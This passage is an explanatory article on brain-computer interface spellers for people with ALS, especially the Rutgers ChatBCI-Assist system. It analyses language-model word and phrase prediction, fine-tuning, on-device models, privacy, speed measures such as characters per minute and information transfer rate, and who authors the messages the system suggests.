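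MindChat's users also had to reproduce the given wording, so a suggested sentence with the right meaning but different words did not help them, although it would have worked in a real conversation. Tests that require exact copying therefore understate the benefit of phrase suggestions.

### How much better prediction could still add

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested whether more powerful language models would make spellers faster by comparing 14 models with an ideal predictor. They used EEG recordings from 78 healthy volunteers, aged 20 to 35, who had typed with a 36-item P300 speller. A program simulated each volunteer writing the US Declaration of Independence (7,892 characters without punctuation), drawing the score for each flash from that volunteer's recordings. Up to six suggested words replaced the number keys.

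The ideal predictor always predicts the next word correctly. If that word is among the suggestions on the screen, it receives a prior of 1 and all other words receive 0. Otherwise, the speller goes back to letters and predicts each one perfectly. The simulated EEG is still just as noisy, so the program needs flashes to confirm even a perfect prediction. Parthasarathy and colleagues call the resulting speed the word bound. They also calculated a character bound for a speller that predicts every letter perfectly but offers no words.

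The table shows the average speed, in bits of information the user conveys per minute, with a classifier trained on each volunteer's own data.

| Simulated speller | Bits per minute |
|---|---|
| Letters only, random flash order | 51.9 |
| Letters only, best flash order | 54.4 |
| Letters only, perfect prediction (character bound) | 55.9 |
| Older statistical word completion | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 75.1 |
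| GPT-2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-J, the fastest model | 75.4 |
| Perfect word prediction (word bound) | 78.2 |

In this design, even perfect letter prediction would make the best letters-only speller less than 3 percent faster. Word suggestions help far more, but the best models are already close to the limit, since replacing GPT-J with a perfect predictor would increase speed by less than 4 percent. Model size hardly mattered. GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did as well as LLaMA 3.3, which has 70 billion. The pattern was similar when the classifier was trained only on other people's EEG, although all the speeds were lower.

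Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now the brain signal. They estimate that reliable recognition takes at least two rounds of 12 flashes, or three seconds. Each choice among 36 items conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits, so one choice every three seconds gives a ceiling of roughly 103 bits per minute. The word bound reaches 76 percent of that ceiling, and closing the gap would require recognizing the P300 from fewer flashes.

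The word bound applies to spellers that suggest one word at a time, and according to the study, predicting several words could bring a further gain. In the water example, perfect next-word prediction still takes six selections, while a suitable phrase takes one. The ceiling of 103 bits per minute does not rule out this gain, because it counts every selection as one choice among 36 items, regardless of how much text the selection produces. ChatBCI-Assist's phrase suggestions could therefore exceed both limits in characters per minute. Whether they do depends on how often the suggestions include a phrase that matches what the user wants to say.

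The study is also a simulation, so its virtual users never tire, pause to read the suggestions or wait for the language model. MindChat's results show how much such delays can reduce the gain. The simulated users also corrected every mistake, so the language models always ended up with error-free text to work from.

The choice of text probably also favored the large models. The Declaration of Independence appears on many web pages, so models trained on web text have very likely seen it many times and may have recalled some of its words rather than predicted them. The older word-completion method learned from a general collection of American English and had no such advantage. No model has memorized the sentences a person writes to ask a caregiver to adjust a breathing mask, so everyday messages may leave more room for improvement than the 4 percent suggests.

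## What tuning the model to the needs of people with ALS means

Łysoń attributes the success of ChatBCI-Assist to a language model that the Rutgers team adapted to messages about the needs of people with ALS. General models learn mostly from public text such as web pages and books, where people seldom ask someone to move their arm or loosen their breathing mask strap. Adapting the model should make such requests appear on the screen more often.

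### From "water" to a finished request

Łysoń and 张 both use a request for water as their example. In the following version, the suggestions are invented. A user who wants a drink attends to the letter W. Rows and columns flash until the program's confidence in the choice is high enough, and a W appears in the text. The model suggests "want", "warm" and "water". The user attends to "water", the flashes start again, and the word replaces the W. The model then suggests several phrases, and the user selects "Please pour me a glass of water". The 31-character message takes three selections.

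If a caregiver has just asked "Are you thirsty?", the phrase could be on the screen before the user selects anything. Neither article explains how the caregiver's words get into the program. Someone would have to type them, or speech recognition software would have to transcribe them, with occasional mistakes.

Turning "water" into a full request is harder than completing a word on a phone. A program that only continues text from left to right can turn "water" into "water bottle", but not into a sentence that ends in "water". The model has to treat the word as a clue to the user's meaning and build a sentence around it. Designers can instruct the model to do this or train it on pairs of short fragments and complete requests.

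Someone who wanted the water for a plant would ignore the suggested phrases and spell the next word. A suitable phrase might then appear.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on a smaller set of texts of the kind it will be used for. The base model can already produce grammatical text with a broad vocabulary, so the additional texts only need to adjust what it tends to write. A few thousand short messages can noticeably change its output, whereas training a model from scratch takes billions of words.

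The procedure is the same as in the original training. The program gives the model the beginning of a message and checks the probability p that the model assigns to the word that comes next in the message. The error, or loss, is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for the other words and messages.

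Suppose one of the messages is "Please adjust my mask". After "Please adjust my", a general model might give "settings" a probability of 20 percent and "mask" only 0.5 percent, for a loss of 5.3. After tuning on many messages from a sickroom, "mask" might have a probability of 25 percent and a loss of 1.4. The probabilities of all words must add up to 100 percent, so the combined probability of "settings" and the other words falls by the same amount. If the screen shows ten suggestions, "mask" has moved from far down the list to a place where the user can select it.

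Tuning can also adjust the form of the messages the model suggests. Requests to a caregiver are usually short, in the first person and addressed to somebody in the room. Some needs also differ from what a general model would predict. A person with ALS who has trouble swallowing may need a thickened drink, or may only want their mouth moistened, so a glass of water could be the wrong suggestion. A model tuned on enough messages from people in this position can suggest those alternatives.

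### Prompting, context and personal habits

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to get suitable suggestions from a language model. These methods differ in what they change and how long the change lasts.

| Method | What changes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Until someone trains the model again |
| Prompting | The instructions that accompany the user's text | As long as the program includes them |
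| Conversation context | The recent remarks the model receives | Until the program drops those remarks |
| Learning one user's habits | A saved record of the user's messages, or the parameters | From one day to the next |

Rutgers' earlier speller relied on prompting. *ChatBCI* describes this as zero-shot learning, in which the model follows an instruction without worked examples or training for the task. Wang and colleagues also chose prompting for MindChat, and cite being "free from troublesome model training" as an advantage. A designer can rewrite an instruction in minutes and move it to a newer model with few changes. Fine-tuning requires collecting suitable messages and repeating the training for every new base model.

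However, a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned, and the model has to process the instructions every time it makes suggestions. Small models also tend to follow complicated instructions less reliably, and even GPT-4o needed worked examples in MindChat's prompt. Fine-tuning can build the desired behavior into the model's parameters, so a small model can work with a short prompt or none.

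Tuning can make "mask" a likely word in general, but only the context of the conversation shows that the caregiver has just adjusted the mask and is asking whether it is still too tight. Without that context, a tuned model might suggest asking for the same adjustment again. A general model with the context might do better, as MindChat's results for healthcare conversations suggest.

The program could go further by learning a user's habits. It could save the messages a person writes and add the most relevant ones to the prompt, or fine-tune the model on them from time to time. After a few weeks, its suggestions might reflect that this user likes the window open at night and calls the nurse by a nickname. Intel's *Assistive Computing* describes a toolkit for people with motor neuron disease, the group of diseases that includes ALS, that offers "personalized sentence completion" with a fine-tuned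 language model. Like ChatBCI-Assist, Intel's software can be used with a BCI and is designed for the user's own device.

Łysoń writes that the AI in ChatBCI-Assist analyzes the choices made so far and the context of the conversation. These choices are probably the letters, words and phrases the user has already selected in the current exchange, since both Łysoń and 张 mention them alongside the conversation when describing how the system arrives at its next suggestion. The Polish phrase could also include choices from earlier days, but neither article mentions a memory that lasts from one session to the next.

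The experiment could not have shown much benefit from such a memory anyway. In both tests, the volunteers had to reproduce given sentences, or at least their meaning, so they expressed no preferences of their own for the system to learn.

### What is known about the Rutgers model

Neither Łysoń nor 张 names the base model or gives its size. Łysoń mentions tuning but does not describe the messages or where they came from, and 张 does not mention tuning. Hong's manuscript is probably an earlier version of the published paper, and its subtitle supports the basic point that the team retrained a model.

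The source of the messages determines whose needs the model learns. Messages written by people with ALS would be the best guide to what they want to say, but they are private and hard to collect in large numbers. People who write slowly also abbreviate, so their messages may be shorter than they would have liked. Caregivers and clinicians could write examples, though they may think mainly of medical needs and forget gossip, complaints and affection. A larger language model could produce thousands of messages in an afternoon, but these would reflect the assumptions built into it about life with ALS. The news accounts do not say which of these sources, if any, the Rutgers team used.

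They also report no comparison between the tuned model and an untuned copy, which makes Łysoń's explanation of the system's success hard to assess. The volunteers wrote faster with the tuned model than with dictionary prediction, but a dictionary cannot use the conversation or suggest a whole phrase. An untuned language model can do both, so it might have produced much of the same gain.

In simulations by Parthasarathy and colleagues, language models increased typing speed over a conventional speller by up to about 45 percent, or 75 percent when the classifier had learned only from other people's EEG. General-purpose models such as GPT-2 were among the best, and tuning would have to improve on these gains. Tuning may matter more for phrases than for the single words covered in those simulations, because there are many more plausible phrases than plausible next words, and only a few fit on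 the screen.

A 2025 simulation by Memmott and colleagues comes closer to the Rutgers approach because it included a tuned model. The model had 350 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and was further trained on conversational sentences. The simulation compared it with a 12-gram model and with spelling without any language model. A 12-gram model predicts each character from the 11 before it, using counts like the letter tables in early spellers. After "I need my pi", it can use nearly the whole text to predict an L for "pillow", but it cannot use a remark the caregiver made two sentences earlier.

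This design can show whether a small tuned model is worth using instead of a much simpler one. It cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned model differs from the 12-gram model in architecture as well as training. Also, because the sentences are conversational, the design tests tuning to everyday talk, which is broader than the needs of people with ALS.

Measuring what ALS tuning adds would require two versions of ChatBCI-Assist that differ only in the model's parameters, with the same prompt, context and keyboard. The test sentences would have to come from a different source than the tuning messages. Otherwise, the model might suggest a sentence because that sentence, or a very similar one, was in the training data. Neither Łysoń nor 张 reports where the volunteers' sentences came from.

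### Why the model can run on the user's computer

A model's size largely determines which computers can run it. Each parameter typically takes two bytes, so a model with 350 million parameters needs about 0.7 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop may have 16 gigabytes. Size also affects speed, because the computer has to read nearly all the parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The table shows rough estimates for a phrase of eight tokens on a computer that reads 50 gigabytes per second.

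| Parameters | Memory needed | Time for an eight-token phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.7 GB | 0.1 s |
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 0.5 s |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 22 s, if it fits in memory |

Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the memory and time to about a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Even then, the largest of the three would be too big for the laptop.

Tuning makes a small model more useful because the task is narrow. A general model's parameters must cover programming, tax law and dozens of languages, but a speller for bedside requests needs almost none of that. A small model tuned for those requests can match a much larger one on them, even though it would do far worse on most other subjects. It is unclear how small the Rutgers model is. It runs locally, but a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card can run a much larger model than a tablet mounted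 on a wheelchair.

A local model keeps more than the user's finished messages private. ChatBCI's requests to GPT-3.5 included half-finished sentences and words the user later deleted. Someone who began typing a complaint about a caregiver and then deleted it would still have sent that text to a company's computer. A system that uses the conversation as context would also send what visitors and family members said to a remote model, possibly without their knowledge.

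Running the model locally still leaves privacy risks. Anyone in the room can read the screen, and a person who depends on others for everything usually cannot stop them from opening the computer. If the program keeps a record of messages, somebody has to decide who may see it and when to delete it. Tuning adds a risk for people whose messages were used for training, because language models sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training texts word for word. A name or medical detail could appear as a suggestion on a stranger's screen unless the designers removed it beforehand.

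The system also keeps working when the internet connection is unstable, as 张 points out. This matters a lot to someone who needs the device to report that they cannot breathe properly. With a remote model, an outage would at least remove the suggestions, leaving the user to spell letter by letter. A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a remote one.

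*Edge AI-Brain–Computer Interfaces System* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025), a survey of BCIs that run AI on the device itself, lists the same benefits of privacy and independence from outside computers, and names limited computing capacity as a difficulty. In a speller, the language model may have to share one processor with the program that analyzes the EEG, and a delay in either would hold up the user.

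### Messages the training did not anticipate

Tuning makes common requests more probable by making everything else less probable. The release that Targeted News Service redistributed presents the system as a possible help for people with "ALS and other impairments", but the tuned model may suit people with other impairments less well. Someone paralyzed by a stroke also needs water and pillows, but may want to talk about exercises and recovery, which would seldom come up in messages from people with a progressive disease. People with ALS also want to say things unrelated to their care.

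Jokes, for example, usually depend on an ending the listener does not expect, but a language model ranks endings by how expected they are. The suggestions may help with the setup, but the user will probably have to spell out the punchline. At several seconds per letter, the moment for the joke may have passed before they finish. A larger or untuned model would offer a wider range of endings but have much the same difficulty.

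The name of a relative is hard to predict for another reason. Tuning on other people's messages can't teach the model that this user has a niece called Xanthe. After the user has spelled the name once, the model can pick it up from the conversation, and a program with a lasting memory could offer it again the next day. A family member could also enter a list of names when setting up the device.

It could even make the name slower to spell if the program used the tuned model to set the prior probability of each letter. Neither Łysoń nor 张 says whether ChatBCI-Assist does this. For the user with the medium response in the earlier 40-key example, selecting X takes five rounds of flashes, or 16.1 seconds, if all keys start out equally likely. If the model gives X a prior probability of 0.1 percent, it takes eight rounds, or 24.6 seconds.

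Legal instructions need exact wording. Suppose the user wants to write "My sister may decide for me only if both doctors agree". A model tuned on care messages could well suggest "My sister can make decisions for me", which is fluent and on the right subject but leaves out the condition. The user would have to notice the omission and spell out the rest, and a tired person may be tempted to accept the suggestion as it is. Dictionary prediction would not cause this problem, because it only completes the word the user has begun.

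A new symptom can be more dangerous, because the closest familiar message may lead a caregiver to respond wrongly. Someone who cannot move their legs has a raised risk of blood clots, and "My left calf is hot and swollen" could be a sign of one. If the tuning messages contained many complaints about uncomfortable positions, the model may suggest "My left leg hurts" after the user types "My left". A caregiver who reads that will probably move the leg instead of calling the doctor the user needs.

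Designers can reduce these problems without giving up the tuning. They can include general text among the tuning messages so that the model keeps more of its original range. They can also combine the probabilities of the tuned model and its base model:

P(word) = λ × P_tuned(word) + (1 − λ) × P_base(word)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the tuned model. If the tuned model gives "swollen" a probability of 0.001 percent and the base model gives it 2 percent, a λ of 0.8 results in about 0.4 percent. That is 400 times the tuned model's figure, but the word may still rank too low to appear before the user selects its first letter. Running two complete models would double the memory needed, but designers can avoid most of that increase by storing the tuning as a small set of extra parameters that the program switches on and off.

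## What the speed figures measure

Rutgers reported its results in characters per minute, the length of the finished text divided by the time it took to produce. The ten volunteers averaged 19.7 in exact copying and 30.7 in meaning-based writing, nearly two and nearly three times the respective speeds with dictionary prediction. Łysoń adds that the volunteers found the system less tiring.

The news accounts omit the speed of dictionary prediction, but it can be estimated from the reported ratios, which were just short of two and three. Half of 19.7 is 9.85 and a third of 30.7 is about 10.2, so if the same dictionary speed was used for both ratios, it must have been slightly above 10 characters per minute. A reasonable estimate is 10.5, which would give ratios of 1.88 and 2.92. At that speed, the 26-character sentence "I would like to have water" takes two and a half minutes, compared with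 79 seconds at 19.7 characters per minute.

Neither Łysoń nor 张 reports how accurate the selections were, how much the volunteers differed, how many sentences they wrote, how long the sessions lasted or what statistical tests the team ran. Speeds could differ widely between people. In *ChatBCI*, the seven volunteers' copying speeds ranged from 1.06 to 4.73 characters per minute, with a standard deviation of almost half the mean. If the ten new volunteers varied in the same proportion, the 95 percent confidence interval around 19.7 would run from about 13 to 26.

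Ten people can be enough to show that one system is faster than another if each person tries both. If the two were equally fast, the chance of all ten volunteers doing better with the new one would be 1 in 1,024. The size of the gain is much harder to estimate because it can vary widely between people. Among ChatBCI's seven users, suggestions made one person slightly slower and two people five times as fast.

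The effort ratings are weaker evidence than the speeds. Volunteers can tell which version is new because its screen offers whole phrases, and knowing this may influence their answers. A sentence that takes half as long to type is less tiring for that reason alone. The order of the tests could also have affected the ratings, as it probably affected ChatBCI's results.

### Two ways to write faster

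Every speed in characters per minute is the product of two factors:

characters per minute = selections per minute × characters per selection

The number of selections per minute depends on how quickly the computer recognizes the P300, and on pauses and reading time. The number of characters per selection depends on the suggestions, and on how many selections the user wastes on mistakes and corrections. For a long time, most research aimed to increase the number of selections per minute. Mora-Cortes and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the usual way to increase typing speed was to improve the signal processing or the flashes.

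*ChatBCI* lists every volunteer's selections, characters and times, so its results can be split into the two factors. The table does this using the totals for all seven people.

| Task | Selections per minute | Characters per selection | Characters per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying letter by letter | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Copying with suggestions | 1.60 | 1.55 | 2.48 |
| Improvising with suggestions | 1.52 | 5.68 | 8.66 |

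The selection rate hardly changed, because ChatBCI always ran eight rounds of flashes. Nearly all of the gain came from producing more text per selection. Letter-by-letter copying produced less than one character per selection because so many selections were errors or deletions.

The speeds in the last column differ a little from the published averages of 0.97, 2.76 and 8.53 because *ChatBCI* averages the seven volunteers' individual speeds, which gives more weight to people who finish quickly. Suggestions made copying 2.8 times as fast by the published averages and 2.6 times as fast by total time. An average from ten people, such as 19.7, can shift in the same way.

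Language priors can also raise the selection rate somewhat. *Evaluation Of P300 Speller Performance Using Large Language Models* (Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that models that predicted only letters increased typing speed by about 10 percent, while GPT-2 increased it by about 40 percent when it predicted several words. Letter prediction affects only the selection rate, so the larger gain must come mostly from the extra text per selection.

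News accounts of ChatBCI-Assist give only its overall speed of 19.7 characters per minute, without the number of selections per minute or characters per selection. That speed could mean about five selections per minute with 3.9 characters each, or eight with 2.5 each. A system with five selections per minute would depend on good suggestions and slow down badly when the user had something unusual to write, while one with eight would be faster for spelling.

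Łysoń warns that the threefold gain should not be taken as a threefold improvement in reading the brain, since the AI may prepare most of a message in the meaning-based test. ChatBCI's results support that warning. Improvising produced text about nine times as fast as spelling, but the computer recognized no more choices per minute.

### Information transfer rate

BCI researchers have long compared systems by information transfer rate, the number of bits per minute that the user's selections convey. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For a keyboard with N keys and a probability P of a correct selection, the usual formula is:

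bits per selection = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

The term log₂ N is what a selection conveys if it is always correct. The other two terms are zero or negative, and they subtract the information lost to errors. With 40 keys and 95 percent accuracy:

- log₂ 40 = 5.32
- 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 = −0.07
- 0.05 × log₂(0.05/39) = −0.48

The result is about 4.77 bits per selection. If a selection takes 12 seconds, the user makes five per minute and conveys 23.9 bits per minute. At 78 percent accuracy, a selection conveys only 3.40 bits, and it would convey none if the computer picked keys at random.

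This measure, expressed in bits per minute, has the advantage of applying to systems as different as a switch with four options and a keyboard with 40. *Brain Computer Interface Technology*, a review of the field's first international meeting, reported that systems of that time reached at most 5 to 25 bits per minute, and called for objective methods of comparison.

The formula treats all keys as equally likely to be the one the user wants, which is wrong for a speller with a good language model. Suppose a caregiver asks "Are you thirsty?" and the model assigns "Yes, please" a probability of 90 percent. Choosing that key conveys only −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, but the formula counts 4.77 bits. The formula measures how much the user could convey with a selection, regardless of the length of the text on the key.

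*ChatBCI* therefore multiplies the rate by the number of characters per selection, so that longer suggestions count for more. For the improvised sentences, this gives 64.76 bits per minute. The calculation assumes every selection was correct, although about 7 percent were wrong. It also uses the planned 24.56 seconds per selection, although the volunteers took about 39. A second version of the measure reaches 83.46 bits per minute by counting each character in the suggested words as an additional option, which gives about 72 options on a keyboard with 40 keys.

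The ordinary formula, applied to 40 keys and the measured accuracy and time, gives about 7.0 bits per minute for improvising and 6.8 for copying with suggestions. Both are near the bottom of the range from the first international meeting. The volunteers conveyed information at almost the same rate in the two tasks, but the text grew about three times as fast when they improvised. GPT-3.5 supplied most of the letters in the improvised sentences, and multiplying the bit rate by characters per selection counts those letters as the user's.

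### When the measures disagree

Keystroke savings are the share of selections the user avoids compared with spelling every letter:

keystroke savings = (normal keystrokes − actual keystrokes) ÷ normal keystrokes

*ChatBCI* calculates keystroke savings without counting mistakes and corrections, so the savings measure how good the suggestions are but not how well the computer recognizes the P300. They also don't measure time, which fell only about half as much as keystrokes for users in Wang and colleagues' MindChat study.

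Three hypothetical spellers show how much the measures can differ. Each has 40 keys, and the user corrects every mistake. A correct selection moves the user one step towards the finished text, and a wrong one moves them one step back because they have to delete it. The average progress per selection is therefore P − (1 − P) steps, where P is the accuracy. This is 0.9 steps at 95 percent accuracy and 0.56 at 78 percent. A step is one letter on the first two spellers and averages two characters on the third.

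| Speller | Accuracy | Time per selection | Keystroke savings | Bits per minute | Characters per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only, long flashing | 95% | 12 s | 0% | 23.9 | 4.5 |
| Letters only, short flashing | 78% | 8 s | 0% | 25.5 | 4.2 |
| Word suggestions, long flashing | 95% | 15 s | 50% | 19.1 | 7.2 |

The speller with short flashing has the highest information transfer rate of the three, measured in bits per minute, but its user produces the least text. The speller with word suggestions has the lowest rate because reading the suggestions slows down each selection, but its user writes much faster than the others. Keystroke savings do not distinguish between the two letters-only spellers.

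For someone who needs to be understood, characters per minute is the most useful of these measures as long as the text is fixed in advance, because a higher speed then always means the same sentence is finished sooner. Exact copying fixes the text, so 19.7 is the easier of the two Rutgers figures to interpret. Like MindChat's copying test, though, it may understate how much phrase suggestions help in daily life.

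### The same request at different lengths

In meaning-based writing, users have no fixed text to reproduce. "I want water" has 12 characters and "Please bring me a glass of water" has 32. If each is available on a single key and a selection takes 12 seconds, a user writes at 60 characters per minute with the short version and 160 with the long one, even though both take one selection and ask for water. Keystroke savings are also slightly higher for the longer wording, at 97 percent compared with 92.

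The result of such a test depends on which text the team counted. If the given sentence was "I want water" and the volunteer selected the polite version, the finished text has 32 characters and the given sentence has 12. Łysoń writes that the number of characters in the finished message grows without a proportional increase in conscious choices, which suggests that Rutgers counted the finished text. That would also match *ChatBCI*, where typing speed is the number of characters in the sentence divided by the time to write it. Neither point is conclusive, because *ChatBCI* had only one text to count.

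If Rutgers did count the finished text, more polite wording could account for the whole difference between the two tests. The average speed was 19.7 characters per minute when users copied a sentence and 30.7, or 56 percent higher, when they could reword it. "I would like to have water" has 26 characters, and "Could you please bring me a glass of water" has 42, or 62 percent more. At those speeds, copying the short sentence takes 79 seconds and producing the long one takes 82, so a person asking for water would save no time by rewording the request.

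Even if the finished messages were longer than the given ones in this way, the user would still get the request across 1.8 times as fast with ChatBCI-Assist as with dictionary prediction, which takes about 149 seconds to copy the short sentence. If the finished messages were no longer than the given ones, the request would take 51 seconds, and the user would communicate it nearly three times as fast. The average length of the finished messages would be enough to decide between these two possibilities.

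Characters per minute is also unfair to the dictionary in this test. A sensible user who had to spell and could choose the wording would write "water please", which has 12 characters and takes less than half as long as the full sentence. But the dictionary user's speed in characters per minute would stay about the same, because both the text and the time shrink. The measure therefore favors systems that lengthen messages over users who shorten them. Time per understood message would be fair to both.

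Someone also has to decide whether a message has kept its meaning. The news accounts do not identify the judge, whose standards could affect the measured speed considerably. A lenient judge would accept "I'm thirsty" for "I would like to have water", so the volunteer could stop there. A strict one might insist on a request, which would require more selections. The volunteers could not settle this by explaining what they meant, because the sentences were not their own. An automatic comparison would be consistent, but programs that score similarity often rate "I want water" and "I don't want water" as close because they share a subject and most of their words. It would be most convincing to have several people compare the two sentences without knowing which system produced the message, and to report how often they agree.

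In exact copying, anyone who types a wrong letter must correct it or lose accuracy. When only the meaning counts, a volunteer can leave "I want watet" as it is and finish sooner. That is reasonable in real life, but part of the higher speed would then come from skipped corrections.

### How much of the gain belongs to the language model

ChatBCI-Assist differs from many older spellers in both its suggestions and its adaptive stopping. If the dictionary version also stopped adaptively, the nearly twofold gain in exact copying is almost entirely due to the language model. If it ran a fixed number of rounds, part of the gain is due to adaptive stopping, which would have helped the dictionary version just as much.

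That part can be estimated from the two factors of typing speed. In the earlier 40-key example, adaptive stopping made selections 1.5 times as fast for the user with the medium response. If the new system alone had this advantage, the total gain of 1.88 would be 1.5 × 1.25, and the language model would have increased the text per selection by only a quarter.

MindChat's results make both cases plausible, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which applies. In error-free simulations by Wang and colleagues, typing isolated everyday remarks took 1.26 times as many keystrokes with a dictionary as with GPT-4o, close to the gain of 1.25. For replies in healthcare conversations, the figure was 1.87, which would explain almost the entire gain without adaptive stopping.

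To reach the baseline speed of 10.5 characters per minute, the dictionary version must have made at least four or five selections per minute, about twice ChatBCI's planned rate and three times its actual one. ChatBCI's planned timing allows 2.44 selections per minute, so a dictionary version with that timing would need 4.3 characters per selection, more than word completion can provide. Even perfect completion after the first letter of each word yields only 2.2 characters per selection in "I would like to have water".

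The baseline probably stopped adaptively too, since the obvious way to build one is to replace only the language model. If so, most of the nearly twofold gain comes from the suggestions. But the baseline may instead have used a shorter fixed schedule. Five rounds without the one-second pauses, followed by the usual two-second break, would take 11.1 seconds and fit the estimated speed equally well. Testing both kinds of suggestions with both stopping rules would show how much of the gain comes from the suggestions, and whether suggestions and adaptive stopping help each other. A good prior makes adaptive stopping faster, so the combined gain could be larger than the product of the two separate gains.

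### Comparisons with other spellers

ChatBCI-Assist's 30.7 characters per minute is 3.6 times the 8.53 that *ChatBCI* describes as a record, but the two speeds come from different tasks. The 8.53 comes from improvised sentences, which writers could change to suit the suggestions. In the Rutgers meaning-based test, a given sentence limited which suggestions were useful. That makes the new task harder and puts ChatBCI-Assist at a disadvantage in the comparison.

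Exact copying allows the closer comparison, with ChatBCI-Assist at 19.7 characters per minute and ChatBCI at 2.76, a ratio of seven, although the people, sentences, language models and stopping rules differed. Faster selection probably explains much of the improvement. With perfect prediction of every next word, the water sentence yields 4.3 characters per selection, so typing 19.7 characters per minute would take 4.5 selections per minute. ChatBCI's users made 1.6. Unless ChatBCI-Assist often offered whole phrases of the given sentence on a single key, its selections must have been nearly three times as fast. The estimated dictionary baseline of 10.5 characters per minute is also higher than ChatBCI's record with GPT-3.5, which again suggests much faster selections.

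Rutgers' claim that ChatBCI-Assist is "one of the fastest" systems of its kind is reasonably well supported by comparison with other P300 spellers. The best average in the 2025 comparison of flashing patterns was 14.6 characters per minute. *ChatBCI* lists 5.28 for a speller with the commercial program WordQ2 and 3.63 for one with a German dictionary. ChatBCI-Assist's lead among all EEG systems is less clear. The error-free simulations of MindChat are equivalent to roughly 18 characters per minute for everyday remarks and 25 for healthcare replies, both with exact copying. Real users make mistakes and would be slower, but a flicker-based system could plausibly match ChatBCI-Assist's 19.7.

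## Who writes the message when the system suggests it

Characters per minute is calculated the same way whether the user spelled a sentence or picked it ready-made. A caregiver who reads "Please pour me a glass of water" will also take it as the user's own words in either case. Whether the caregiver is right to do so depends on four things.

Identification means the computer picked the item the user was attending to. Endorsement means the user understands the finished message and accepts it as their own. Composition means the user chose the words. A workable alternative means the user could have said something else with a bearable amount of time and effort.

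A person can endorse a message they did not compose, as when they sign a printed birthday card. They can also compose a message that the computer gets wrong, as when they spell "water" and get "watet". That mistake is easy to see. But if the computer picks "Please lower my head" when the user was attending to "Please raise my head", the caregiver sees a fluent sentence and has no reason to doubt it.

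Only the user can report whether they endorse a message. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a man with ALS and a speech implant produced 183,060 sentences over nearly two years and labeled 92 percent of them as at least mostly correct. A P300 speller could collect the same judgment, but the user would have to make one more selection per message.

### How much of a letter comes from the language model

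In August 2026, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues posted a study of identification on the medical preprint server medRxiv. According to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026), they re-decoded 3,373 selections that 47 people with ALS had made on P300 spellers. They combined the brain signal with 25 language priors, from simple letter-counting models to one with 46.7 billion parameters, and calculated how much of the change in the letters' probabilities came from each source.

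The language prior accounted for 8.6 percent on average and the brain signal for the other 91.4 percent. The split would be similar if the signal made the right letter 1,000 times as likely as its nearest rival and the prior made it twice as likely. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied odds become sums, the prior would then contribute about 9 percent of the total. The prior's median share was only 2.9 percent, so it probably mattered little in most cases and a great deal in a few, perhaps where the brain signal was weak.

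In 4.4 percent of selections, or roughly one letter in a 26-character sentence, the combined system chose the right letter when the brain signal alone would have led to a wrong one. This figure is a share of all selections, although Yesil Science also describes it as the share of errors the AI corrected. If the signal alone got 20 percent of letters wrong, the prior would have corrected 22 percent of those errors. The article has no figure for how often the prior turns a correctly read letter into a wrong one, which would matter more for the user's control.

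The study covers only how letters are identified, so it does not show who writes a suggested phrase. When a user selects "Please pour me a glass of water", the brain signal alone may identify the key, even though the language model supplied every word on it. The model's share of that selection would then be close to zero by the study's measure. The 8.6 percent figure is therefore not the AI's share of a message written with ChatBCI-Assist.

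### Do suggestions steer what people say?

The screen has room for only a few phrases, and saying anything else takes many more selections. The worry is that users will therefore often accept a phrase that is close enough to what they meant, so the system will shape what they say even if it identifies every choice correctly.

It is safe to assume that ChatBCI-Assist can show only a few suggestions at a time, because every extra phrase takes up screen space and reading time. MindChat offered two sentences at a time, but the news accounts give no number for ChatBCI-Assist. Variety matters as much as the number of suggestions, since five rewordings of one request give the user only one thing to say.

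Suppose a caregiver asks "Are you comfortable?" and the screen offers "Yes, I'm fine, thank you", but the user wants to say "My neck hurts a bit". If each selection takes 12 seconds, accepting the suggested answer takes 12 seconds, while spelling out the user's 19-character sentence takes almost four minutes. With word suggestions, the sentence would take 58 seconds at the 19.7 characters per minute of the exact copying test, nearly five times as long as the ready-made answer. At the estimated dictionary speed, it would take 109 seconds. ChatBCI-Assist thus makes it faster than before for users to write their own words, but accepting a suggested answer is faster still.

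Whether users accept phrases that are close to what they mean is less certain. The most detailed record is in *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025). Tobias Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate, saved 19,764 of his messages over seven months. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on most of them, and Weinberg typed with its suggestions available for three months. He accepted one or more suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3 percent. During more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

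But Weinberg types on a full phone keyboard at about 31 words per minute without suggestions, roughly eight times the Rutgers copying speed. He could write five words of his own in about ten seconds, and he could dismiss a suggestion by typing on. His record shows how seldom a person may accept suggestions when typing is fast, but it is weak evidence of how often someone who needs a minute to write a short sentence would accept them.

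*Why So Serious?* (2024), an earlier study led by Weinberg, included people for whom typing is harder, three of whom used eye gaze. When asked what mattered more in a humorous remark, three of the seven participants chose timing and four chose expressiveness. One said they sometimes had to "sacrifice what you would want to say" because it was too long. The team also built four interfaces that gave users different amounts of control over AI-written jokes. Weinberg and colleagues later summarized the study as showing that, under time pressure, some users would give up some authorship for speed, while others worried about authenticity.

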